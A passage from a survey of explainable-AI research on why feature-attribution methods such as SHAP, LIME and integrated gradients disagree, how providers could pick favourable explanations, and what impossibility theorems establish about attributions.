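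Different ways of filling a patch produced contradictory maps. Water looks dark in radar images, so filling a patch with the lowest pixel value made it resemble water, and dry land then looked important in almost every scene. When patches were filled with the average value of dry land instead, real water counted in favour of the prediction in some scenes and against it in others. Shuffling the pixels within each patch highlighted the shorelines, because it destroyed the boundary between water and land. Patch size also mattered. The largest squares, which covered a sixteenth of the image, had the highest scores, but one square could contain both a narrow river and its banks, and its single score couldn't show which of them mattered.

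Schlegel and Hänsch then checked the maps with a deletion test, which removes regions in order of importance. If a map is faithful, the network's performance should drop sharply early on. They first deleted regions by adding random noise, but the network classified the noisy regions as water and no longer reliably detected the real water. They had to redesign the test, replacing water with the average value of land and land with the average value of water.

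Under the new test, maps made with the lowest pixel value did badly. The overlap between predicted and real water, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed near 0.8 until the deletions reached the water. Maps made with the land average did well in scenes where they ranked water first. In one group of scenes, the overlap fell to about 0.3 after 30 percent of the regions were deleted. These maps did much worse where they ranked land first.

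Even this result depends on the test's design. The test deletes water by painting it over with land, much as the land-average explainer does, which may give that explainer an advantage. Schlegel and Hänsch also suspect that pixel shuffling sometimes scored well because, in scenes with only small patches of water, almost any damage to the water also damages a shoreline. The evidence comes from one network and 44 test images. Still, it shows that the same explainer can give contradictory explanations when a user changes a setting that most people would consider a technical detail.

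### Equally accurate models with different explanations

All the conflicts so far are between explanations of a single model. Explanations can also differ because two models with about the same accuracy make the same prediction for different reasons. Each explanation may then be correct for its own model, so a better explainer would not remove the difference.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 79 to 83 percent. He then compared the SHAP attributions of each pair of models on the test cases where all five models predicted the same outcome. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the comparisons. Across 20 of the datasets, the top three features differed by at least one in 76.8 percent of comparisons and had none in common in 8 percent.

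In the COMPAS data, logistic regression and XGBoost, a model built from many small decision trees, both labelled certain defendants high risk. The leading feature was age for logistic regression and prior convictions for XGBoost. In census data on income, logistic regression's top three features were education, sex and age, while XGBoost's were marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would investigate the logistic regression but might pass XGBoost, although both made the same predictions for these people.

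The 76.8 percent includes cases where the only difference is a single swap between third and fourth place, so the 8 percent with nothing in common is a better guide to how often the explanations differ completely. The predictions also match only as labels. Two models might both classify a defendant as high risk when one puts the risk at 51 percent and the other at 95, and SHAP would then have quite different amounts to divide.

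The average rank correlation was 0.42 between trees and logistic regression, against 0.68 between two tree-based models, but part of this difference may also come from the explainers. Thackshanaramana explained the trees with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP made for them, and the logistic regression with KernelSHAP. When he applied LIME to all the models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. He attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, which smooth out differences between models, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of using the same explainer for every model.

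He argues that the disagreement comes from the type of model, not from retraining. As a control, he trained XGBoost with different random seeds on the same data and found a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 on 20 datasets, with no variation. This suggests that changing the seed had no effect and that he was comparing each model with a copy of itself.

Other work has found that retraining does change explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examined pairs of near-duplicate features, such as the perimeter and area of a cell nucleus, in 50 XGBoost models trained on the same breast cancer data. SHAP's order for these pairs flipped in 28 to 48 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from random ordering. Perimeter and area both describe size, so swapping them matters less than swapping prior convictions and age, but a researcher who publishes one of them as the key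 predictor may be reporting an accident of training.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared models that classify freight by mode of transport and whose accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. It measured the overlap between their lists of the five most important features overall, not for single predictions, by dividing the number of features two lists share by the number of distinct features across both. The average overlap was 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five, and pairs ranged from 0.11, or one shared feature, to complete agreement. After retraining, two tree-based models mostly kept their top five features, with average overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76, but a basic neural network averaged only 0.38.

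Similarly accurate models sometimes agree on which feature matters most. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), 27 such models from two families had the same top feature for almost every wine in a test set. The paper interprets this as a real dominant influence shared by the models, and notes that the dataset is fairly simple. But this level of agreement appears to come from LIME's explanations. With SHAP, the models differed on the top feature in 10 to 12 percent of comparisons, so LIME may have hidden some differences.

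A developer who has trained several candidate models can check for this problem before choosing one. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between the models' explanations of each case. When the average was above 0.7, an additional model agreed with the explanation 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when it was below 0.5. He chose and tested these thresholds on the same data, so they may work less well elsewhere. Outside auditors and rejected applicants can't run the check because they can query only the model the lender chose.

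## Why explainers disagree and what that leaves to choice (2019–2026)

Explainers often disagree because they calculate different things. One measures how fast a model's output would change if a feature changed slightly, while another divides the output among the features. Both can be right about the same model and still rank its features in opposite orders. A user therefore has to decide which quantity matters and, for many methods, what to compare the input with. A user with a stake in the result can use these decisions to influence it.

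### One model, several correct answers

Suppose a model multiplies two features, so that $f=x_1x_2$, and the input is $(1,3)$. The output is 3, and the explainers give these attributions:

| Explainer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 2) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 3 |

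The gradient is larger for $x_1$ because the model multiplies any small change in $x_1$ by 3 and any small change in $x_2$ by 1. Gradient times input gives 3 for each feature, which counts their joint effect twice, as in the credit example.

To get the Shapley values for the baseline (0, 2), start from that baseline, which scores 0. Changing $x_1$ to 1 first raises the output to 2. If $x_2$ has already changed to 3, changing $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 3. The average is 2.5. Changing $x_2$ first adds nothing, because $x_1$ is still 0, and changing it second adds 1, so its average is 0.5. With the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ already has the right value and gets no credit, which leaves all 3 points for $x_2$. In general, the Shapley value of $x_1$ for a baseline $(b_1,b_2)$ is

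$$\phi_1=(x_1-b_1)\,\frac{x_2+b_2}{2}$$

which is the difference in $x_1$ times the average of the two values of $x_2$.

All three baselines score 0 and all three pairs of attributions sum to 3, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one baseline, even though the choice reverses the ranking. Integrated gradients gives the same three pairs for this model, so switching to that method would not resolve the disagreement.

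The answers look less contradictory if $x_1$ is days worked, $x_2$ is the daily rate and the output is pay, because each attribution is correct for its own comparison. Someone who worked one day at a rate of 3 earned 3 more than a volunteer who worked one day for nothing, entirely because of the rate. The same person also earned 3 more than someone with a rate of 2 who worked no days, mostly because they worked a day.

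LIME's answer depends on its neighbourhood, meaning how far its perturbations spread from the input. If $x_1$ moves by $a$ and $x_2$ by $b$, the output becomes

$$(1+a)(3+b)=3+3a+b+ab$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, the terms $3a$ and $b$ together add 0.4, while the curved term $ab$ adds only 0.01. When both are 0.01, the first two terms add 0.04 and the curved term adds 0.0001. In a narrow enough neighbourhood the model is almost linear, with slopes of 3 and 1, so the slopes of a linear fit approach the gradient.

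In a wide neighbourhood, the fit can differ a lot from the gradient. It doesn't in this example because evenly scattered noise makes $ab$ cancel out on average. But if a model cubes a single feature, its slope at an input of 1 is 3, while a regression on normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a coefficient of $3+3\sigma^2$. That coefficient is 3.03 when $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 6 when $\sigma$ is 1.

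This limit applies only when LIME adds continuous noise to the feature values, as a variant called C-LIME does. The original LIME switches features on and off, so it can't change them by small amounts. When its neighbourhood is narrowed, almost all the weight goes to perturbations that switch off one feature. In the product example, setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0, so the coefficients approach 3 and 3. If all four on/off combinations have equal weight, the coefficients are 1.5 and 1.5. A user who changes only the neighbourhood's width can therefore make LIME reproduce either gradient times input or the Shapley values for a baseline of zero.

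### Eight explainers as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that such differences follow a common pattern. They covered the six explainers that Krishna and colleagues had compared, plus C-LIME and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. All eight fit a linear model $g$ to the black box $f$ around an input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

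Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and its distribution $Z$ defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ after the change. Some explainers match the model's outputs and others match its slopes.

| Explainer | Neighbourhood | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus normal noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normal noise | Slopes |
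| Gradient | Input plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number ever closer to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on inputs that keep most features | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
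| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |

The table assumes a baseline of zero. DeepLIFT, GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation do not fit the pattern.

If a model is too complicated for a linear explanation, no linear explanation can fit it everywhere. Han and colleagues formalise this in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of the permitted kind can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$.

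The product model shows where such an error comes from. It scores 3 with both features kept and 0 when either or both are set to zero. In any linear model, the score with both features plus the score with neither equals the sum of the two scores with a single feature. For the product model, those totals are 3 and 0. A linear explanation's errors on the four inputs must together make up this difference of 3, so at least one of them is 0.75 or more.

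The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. To prove it, Han and colleagues find an input where the explanation fails and then choose a neighbourhood that contains it, which may be one that no user cares about. The theorem does show that asking which explainer is best makes no sense until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

To help users choose, Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery. If the black box is a linear model, the explainer should be able to return that model. For $f=2x_1+5x_2$ at the input $(10,1)$, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the coefficients, 2 and 5. The other five fail the test because they return each coefficient times its feature's value, 20 and 5, which also reverses the ranking of the two features.

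For continuous features such as income, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the three methods that pass, or versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input that omit the final multiplication by the input. For features that are present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for features with several separate values, such as number of children, and suggest designing a new method with perturbations suited to such features.

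An explainer that only switches features on and off can completely miss the effect of a continuous feature. If a model outputs $\sin(\pi x)$ and the input is $x = 1$, the output is 0 whether the feature is kept or replaced with zero. The explainer would assign the feature no effect, although the output rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$.

Han and colleagues also found that the choice of test can determine which explainer scores best. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on national life expectancy data, then altered the features that each explainer had ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, altering these features should hardly change the prediction. When they replaced the features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Each group did best on the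 kind of change its own formula uses, an advantage that may also have helped one of Schlegel and Hänsch's explainers in their deletion test.

### Slopes or contributions

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, start from the opposite standard, that an ideal attribution for a linear model is proportional to the coefficient times the feature's value, which gives 20 and 5 in the example above. The plain gradient fails by that standard because it measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, not how much each feature contributed to it. Koenen and Wright consider the method that Han and colleagues recommend for continuous data unsuitable for explaining an individual prediction.

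This dispute can't be settled mathematically, because the two standards suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know what a one-unit change would do needs the slopes, 2 and 5, while someone who wants to know where the 25 points came from needs the contributions, 20 and 5. Both standards also depend on how the data are recorded. If $x_1$ is measured in units ten times as large, its value becomes 1 and its slope becomes 20, which reverses the gradient's ranking without changing the model's predictions. Contributions don't depend on the size of the unit, but they do depend on where zero lies. A temperature recorded as 0 degrees Celsius would contribute nothing, but the same temperature recorded as 32 degrees Fahrenheit would contribute something.

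Koenen and Wright sort attribution methods for neural networks into four groups according to what they measure:

- sensitivity to small changes, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad
- contributions relative to a fixed reference point, often zero, such as gradient times input
- contributions relative to a baseline the user chooses, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT
- contributions relative to the average prediction, such as methods that approximate Shapley values with many baselines

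They illustrated the differences with simulated data in which the outcome was $X_1+X_2+X_3^2+X_4$ plus random noise. A network learned the relationship from 2,000 cases. $X_2$ averages 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. For a case where $X_2$ is exactly 2, a well-trained network should give it an attribution of about 1 with the gradient, 2 with gradient times input, and 0 with integrated gradients measured from the average case. A feature can look important or irrelevant depending on the method, even when every method is applied correctly.

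Koenen and Wright also repeated Krishna and colleagues' comparison on COMPAS and again found that the methods ranked features differently. But when they compared each feature's attributions across all the defendants, most methods, except the plain gradient ones, correlated highly. Both findings can be true. Suppose one method gives a feature attributions of 2, 3 and 4 for three defendants, and another gives 0, 1 and 2 because it uses a different baseline. The two methods correlate perfectly, but the feature might rank first for the first defendant under one method and last under the other. Koenen and Wright conclude that most of the disagreement comes from how methods measure effects and which baseline they use, rather than from some explanations being worse than others.

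The simulated formula is an easier case because each feature acts separately, so each one's contribution is clear once the baseline is fixed. In the product model, the contributions remain unclear even with a fixed baseline, because the effect of each feature depends on the other.

### Regions where explainers agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) deal with such joint effects, which statisticians call interactions. They compare methods that remove features, and they attribute disagreement between these methods both to how a method credits interactions and to how it fills in absent features when features depend on one another. Interventional and conditional SHAP, for example, fill in absent features differently.

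Their example is the model $f=3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$, where $x_2$ is 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, and $x_1$ averages 0. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, a method that evaluates $x_1$ alone assigns it a score of 0, because its positive and negative effects cancel across the population. A method that credits $x_1$ with the whole interaction assigns it 3. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two features, so $x_1$ gets 1.5.

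If the analysis includes only cases where $x_2$ is 1, the first term of the model becomes $3x_1$ and all three methods give $x_1$ an attribution of 3. Restricting the cases also removes the second source of disagreement. In the full population, $x_4$ tends to be higher when $x_3$ is 1, so conditional SHAP gives $x_4$ some of the credit for $x_3$. Among cases with the same $x_3$, it can't, and the two versions of SHAP agree.

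GRANITE searches for such regions automatically. It repeatedly splits the data in two, as a decision tree does, looking for splits that reduce the difference between two chosen explanations. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods fill in absent features the same way, any difference between their attributions is a weighted sum of interactions. Splitting on a feature that causes an interaction therefore addresses the cause of the disagreement. They note that people could not interpret the result if there were too many regions. Each split also leaves fewer records for estimating the attributions.

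Restricting the data makes the explainers agree, but it also changes the comparison. Among cases where $x_2$ is always 1, $x_2$ can't explain any difference, so its attribution is 0. Yet $x_2$ determines whether $x_1$ raises or lowers the output. If $x_2$ is a person's sex, an auditor who sees only the attributions within one region would miss the most important fact about the model. The list of regions still shows that fact, so a fair report has to include the list.

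### Telling real disagreement from apparent disagreement

Before treating a conflict as evidence against an explainer, a user should check that both explainers were set the same task. Sarpong and Commey propose doing this in four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and the same units of input. One might explain a probability and the other a score on a different scale, or one might rank whole regions of an image and the other single pixels.
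2. Compare the baselines and the rules for absent features.
3. Estimate how far each result is from what the method would give with many more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps leave the conflict unexplained.

The protocol would have excluded some well-known comparisons. Krishna and colleagues' comparison of explainers on images fails at the first step because some explainers ranked regions and others ranked pixels. Comparing a plain gradient with KernelSHAP fails at the second step. Sarpong and Commey say it would be strange if those two methods agreed, since they compute different quantities.

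Sarpong and Commey take the same view of baselines. They cite work in which most features' integrated gradients scores changed sign when the baseline was switched from zero to the average input, with the same model and input. They consider this a fault only if researchers fail to report the baseline or if they present the result as the only correct one.

The protocol is useful for research, but it doesn't help a practitioner choose between explainers that disagree. Few disagreements will remain after all four steps, because two methods with the same output, baseline and rule for absent features often calculate nearly the same thing. A data scientist who follows the steps will therefore usually learn only that the explainers had different specifications.

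### Training models so that explainers agree

Another way to deal with disagreement is to change the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to produce similar attributions under two explainers, the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They added a penalty that rises as the two sets of attributions become less correlated, with an adjustable weight relative to accuracy. They tested the method on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each.

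Agreement rose, including between explainers not used in training. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and integrated gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56 to 79 percent. On an electricity dataset, the increase in agreement reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On all three datasets, the networks remained more accurate than linear models.

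Schwarzschild and colleagues then added features of random numbers to check whether training for agreement had made the explanations meaningless. On the electricity data, at least one of these features reached LIME's top five in 11.8 percent of explanations after ordinary training and 9.1 percent after training for agreement. By chance, this would happen more than 98 percent of the time. The worst case was SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, where training for agreement reduced the figure from 43.1 percent to under 1 percent.

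These results show that training for agreement did not destroy the explanations and sometimes removed obvious errors, but they don't show that the explanations became more faithful. An explainer can ignore random numbers and still rank income and age in the wrong order, and the researchers had no correct attributions to compare with. An increase in faithfulness is plausible, because the training also made the networks more nearly linear, and a linear explanation fits a nearly linear model better. But that increase would apply only to the new model, and explanations of the original model would conflict as much as before.

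Linearity does not seem to fully explain the agreement. When the researchers made other networks about as linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved. One reason may be that explainers can disagree even on a linear model. For $2x_1+5x_2$ at $(10,1)$, the gradient ranks $x_2$ first, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero ranks $x_1$ first. To make them agree, training has to find a model in which the features with the steepest slopes also make the largest contributions, and there is no obvious reason why such a model would be more trustworthy or more accurate.

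Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that agreement between explainers can serve as a sanity check, since the choice of explainer then matters less. Training a model for agreement does make the choice matter less, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence about the model. When two explainers agree about an ordinary model, that is at least some sign that its behaviour is simple around the input, but if the developer has rewarded agreement, it may reflect only the reward. A company could also use such training to remove a conflict that would have made an auditor suspicious.

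### Picking the favourable explanation

If several explanations are correct, whoever chooses among them can pick the most convenient. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this makes post-hoc explainers unsuitable for many of their proposed legal uses. Their argument applies when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things.

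A developer debugging a model wants to find its faults, so several different explanations may help. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial context, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. The bank then has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, and it can do so without building a wrapped model like those of Slack and colleagues, or even changing the model it already uses.

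Bordt and colleagues identified four choices that influence an explanation: the method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data. To show the effect of the method, they applied four explainers to one person's income prediction. One version of SHAP gave the first of 12 features a large attribution, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to the ninth. Counterfactual explanations allow even more choice, since Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each applicant in the German Credit data.

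An artificial example with two groups of people shows the effect of reference data. SHAP explained one person's prediction twice, first with reference data from that person's group and then with data from everyone. The change moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

In the product model with the baseline $(1,0)$, $x_1$ gets no credit because its value is the same in the input and the baseline. Interventional SHAP likewise gives zero attribution to any feature on which an applicant matches all the background records. A lender who compares a rejected woman only with other women will therefore always report that sex played no part, however strongly the model relies on it. The lender could defend this choice by saying that it is natural to compare people with others like them.

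Selecting the background data is a less obvious way to change an explanation. In experiments on real datasets, Laberge and colleagues cut a sensitive feature's attribution by up to 90 percent this way.

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe three ways to pick an explanation without altering the model or the data. A provider can switch to another explainer, change the settings of the current one, or rerun a method that involves randomness until it produces a suitable explanation. Rerunning takes little effort. If LIME leaves a sensitive feature out of its top five in 20 percent of runs, ten runs have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one explanation without it.

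In one example, they ran ten counterfactual algorithms on a rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset, and nine found an explanation. One changed only the applicant's bank account, another changed only "other investments", and several changed many features at once. By switching algorithms, a lender could include any feature in the explanation. Some tools make excluding a feature just as easy. DiCE, which generates several counterfactuals for each case, lets the user list the features it may change. A lender who leaves race off the list will never get an explanation that includes it.

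A provider might choose among explanations for reasons other than hiding discrimination. A lender could give favoured applicants easy advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, while telling others to double their income. An employer could choose an explanation that mentions a missing Python skill and show it next to an advertisement for a Python course. Each explanation would be technically correct, which would make the practice hard to challenge. These scenarios are hypothetical. Bordt and colleagues show that providers have the opportunity and the incentive to choose explanations that suit them, but not how often they do so.

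Bordt and colleagues go further and say that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The product model supports this only in part. Without a baseline, there is no fact about how much $x_1$ contributed, but once the two sides agree on a baseline and a method, the attribution can be calculated and anyone with access to the model can check it. The dispute is therefore about who chooses the baseline and method.

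### Fixing the choices in advance

A regulator could stop lenders from picking the explanation they prefer by specifying the method, its settings, the baseline and the background data before anyone sees the results. With five methods, four sets of background data and three settings for each, a lender would otherwise have 60 explanations to choose from. The rule would leave only one, as long as it also fixed the random seed so that reruns gave the same result.

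*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* recommends a weaker version as a short-term measure: a legal requirement that providers disclose their method and settings. Disclosure would make it harder to change methods from one applicant to the next, but the paper acknowledges that it would not prevent all manipulation. A lender could still pick a favourable method at the start and apply it openly to everyone. For the longer term, the paper calls for independent auditors and for agreed standards on which method to use in which situation, with a say for the people affected.

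*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* also doubts that any one method will be best in every situation, and a regulator who fixes a rule has to decide what the explanation is for. A rule based on slopes might help an applicant improve her chances but would poorly explain what produced her score. If the baseline is an average accepted applicant, the attributions will show what separates her from people who got loans. Attributions for the same model may differ if the baseline is the average of all applicants. Either rule is defensible, but choosing one publicly before a dispute is fairer than letting one side choose afterwards.

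A fixed rule may also be incomplete if it doesn't cover how far an explanation applies. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that nobody can infer anything definite about a model from a single local explanation unless the developer also states that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. A regulator could require such a statement and test it on neighbouring records.

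Bordt and colleagues doubt that even full openness would be enough. They imagine an examiner with access to the source code and training data, who could rule out crude manipulation by checking that the provider had used a standard method with sensible settings. But the examiner would have no basis for objecting to one reasonable model in favour of another, even if SHAP explains the two differently. They conclude that an examiner with this much access should test the model's decisions directly and ignore the provider's explanations. Direct testing is a good way to detect unequal outcomes, but it helps less in identifying which feature caused them.

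A dishonest owner can learn from a published rule which explainer to prepare for, and the scaffolding attack relies on that knowledge. A regulator could reduce the risk by publishing the method but drawing the background records itself, at random, after the lender has submitted the model. This would stop the lender from selecting the data, though a wrapped model might still detect the artificial records that SHAP builds from them.

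The lender would also keep its choice of model. It could train several models of similar accuracy, run the prescribed explainer on all of them and submit the one with the most acceptable attributions. Unlike rerunning LIME, this would commit the lender to using the chosen model for its real decisions.

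## What the impossibility theorems prove (2020–2026)

Fixing the explainer and the baseline in advance stops people from picking a convenient explanation, but the resulting attribution may still not answer the user's question. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and an auditor wants to know whether the model responds to a sensitive feature. From 2020 on, researchers showed that SHAP and similar explainers can give misleading answers to these questions even when the calculation is exact and the model's owner is honest.

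### Shapley's axioms and the questions people ask

Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP by proving that only Shapley values meet their three conditions. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) asked whether the rules behind Shapley values suit explanations. They used a standard list of three axioms from game theory. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every group. The dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a player who never adds anything. Additivity requires that when two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

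Many ways of dividing a payoff satisfy symmetry and the dummy axiom, but only Shapley values also satisfy additivity. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Additivity makes sense for a model that is itself a sum. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what most people would expect.

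For other models the result can be less useful. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features that each average 0, and the input is 1, 2 and 10, so the output is 20. The expected output is 0 unless all three values are known, so each feature gets an attribution of 6.67. That is reasonable if the question is which features were needed, because replacing any of them with its average would reduce the output to 0. It doesn't help someone who wants to know which change would matter most. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by 20, while adding 1 to the third raises it by only 2.

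Attributions can also depend on how many columns record the same fact. In the credit example, late payments got 23 points and debt got 13. Suppose the lender records the debt in both dollars and euros and uses conditional SHAP, under which knowing one figure amounts to knowing both. Late payments now come first in a third of the orders, where they add 20 points, and after at least one debt column in the rest, where they add 26, so their attribution rises to 24. Each debt column gets 6, so debt's total falls from 13 to 12, although no applicant's score has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different figures for a sensitive feature.

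Attributions can also mislead people who want a better outcome. Kumar and colleagues consider the model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0. A person with $x=1$ scores 2, so the attribution for $x$ is 2. Because their value is above average and its attribution is large and positive, this person might conclude that raising $x$ further would help. But 2 is the model's highest possible score, and raising $x$ to 2 would lower the score to 1.

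Kumar and colleagues trace such mistakes to a mismatch between what a person wants to know and what SHAP computes. Even if the baseline for a rejected applicant is an accepted one, the attribution for savings averages the effect of changing savings over many mixtures of the two records, but she can only start from her own record.

These examples show that SHAP can mislead a reader who treats an attribution as advice. They don't show whether a cleverer interpretation of the attributions could avoid the mistake.

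### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a large class of models and questions, no way of interpreting feature attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The paper was released as a preprint in December 2022 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

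In a simple example with one feature $x$ and a baseline of 0, model A's output rises steadily as $x$ increases, while model B's output rises to a peak halfway and then falls.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at $x=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Output at $x=0.5$ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Output at $x=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution at $x=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output at $x=1.1$ | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Completeness requires the attribution at $x=1$ to be 1 for both models, because both outputs have risen by 1 from the baseline. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell the models apart, even though increasing $x$ slightly from there raises A's output and lowers B's.

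Averaging over background data doesn't solve this. If half the background records have $x=0$ and half have $x=0.5$, A's average output is 0.25 and B's is 1, so their attributions become 0.75 and 0. But a third model that outputs −1.5 instead of 0 at $x=0$ and otherwise behaves like B also averages 0.25. Its attribution is 0.75, the same as A's, even though its output still falls when $x$ rises above 1.

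With several features, completeness fixes only the total, so an explainer could in principle signal a slope through the way it divides that total. The theorem therefore needs a second property, linearity. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, linearity requires each feature's attribution to be the one its own function would get alone. Together the two properties force the attribution for feature $j$ in such a model to be

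$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

where $f_j$ is that feature's function, $x_j$ is the person's value and the average is over the background data. The formula contains nothing about what $f_j$ does just above or below $x_j$. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem also has two conditions. First, the class of possible models must include functions that bend, as B does, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Second, the question must concern the model's behaviour near the input, so that the function can bend elsewhere and bring the attribution back to the same value.

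Imagine a test that takes the attributions and answers yes or no to the question "Does raising this feature raise the output?" Its true positive rate is how often it says yes when the answer is yes, and its false positive rate is how often it says yes when the answer is no. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\min_{f\in H_1}\Pr(\text{test says yes})\;\le\;\max_{f\in H_0}\Pr(\text{test says yes})$$

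where $H_1$ contains the models for which the answer is yes and $H_0$ those for which it is no. In other words, the true positive rate a test can guarantee is no higher than its worst false positive rate. The table shows why. A and B have the same attribution, so any test must say yes equally often for both. A test that always says yes to a positive attribution is right about A and wrong about B. One that tosses a coin says yes half the time for each. No test can say yes to 90 percent of models like A and only 10 percent of models like B.

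The same argument applies to recourse (finding a change that would improve a person's outcome) and to checking whether a model relies on a feature it shouldn't use. A zero attribution does not show an auditor that the output is insensitive to the feature near this input. For example, the model $4x(1-x)$ outputs 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, so with a baseline of 0 the attribution at $x=1$ is 0, yet lowering $x$ to 0.9 raises the output to 0.36.

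The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the attributions of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and *The Attribution Impossibility* describes it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both properties.

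### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be simple. In a linear model, a positive attribution for a feature above its average means that raising the feature raises the output, because the slope is the same everywhere.

It also doesn't affect questions about the difference from the baseline. A and B both moved from 0 to 1, so an attribution of 1 is correct for both. A user who wants to know how a score differs from a reference score, and how Shapley's rules divide that difference, gets a correct answer.

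The theorem also doesn't show how well SHAP performs on the models people train in practice. A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including awkward ones like B. If training usually produces curves more like A, reading a positive attribution as "more is better" will usually work. How often it fails depends on the models and the question.

The theorem does not apply to explainers that lack one of the two properties. The plain gradient, for example, is not complete, and it distinguishes A from B, with slopes of 1 and −2. But it only describes very small changes, and Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch result implies that a linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood may fit badly in another.

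Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 would help, a user can run the model at both values and compare the outputs. To check a whole neighbourhood of inputs, the user can try many random changes. If at least 1 percent of the possible changes would lower the score, 300 random trials have about a 95 percent chance of finding one. This approach can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

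Direct querying also has drawbacks. Each new question needs new queries, whereas SHAP produces one list that people use for many purposes. Rare exceptions take many trials to find. A rejected applicant usually can't query the lender's model. An auditor can, but a wrapped model may detect the altered records.

### Recourse can require unstable explanations

Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that, in general, no method that gives a single attribution for each input can be both recourse sensitive and robust. They call a method recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a change that would help whenever one is within reach, and robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the attributions. An explanation designed to give useful advice therefore sometimes has to change sharply between similar people, which early critics had treated as a fault.

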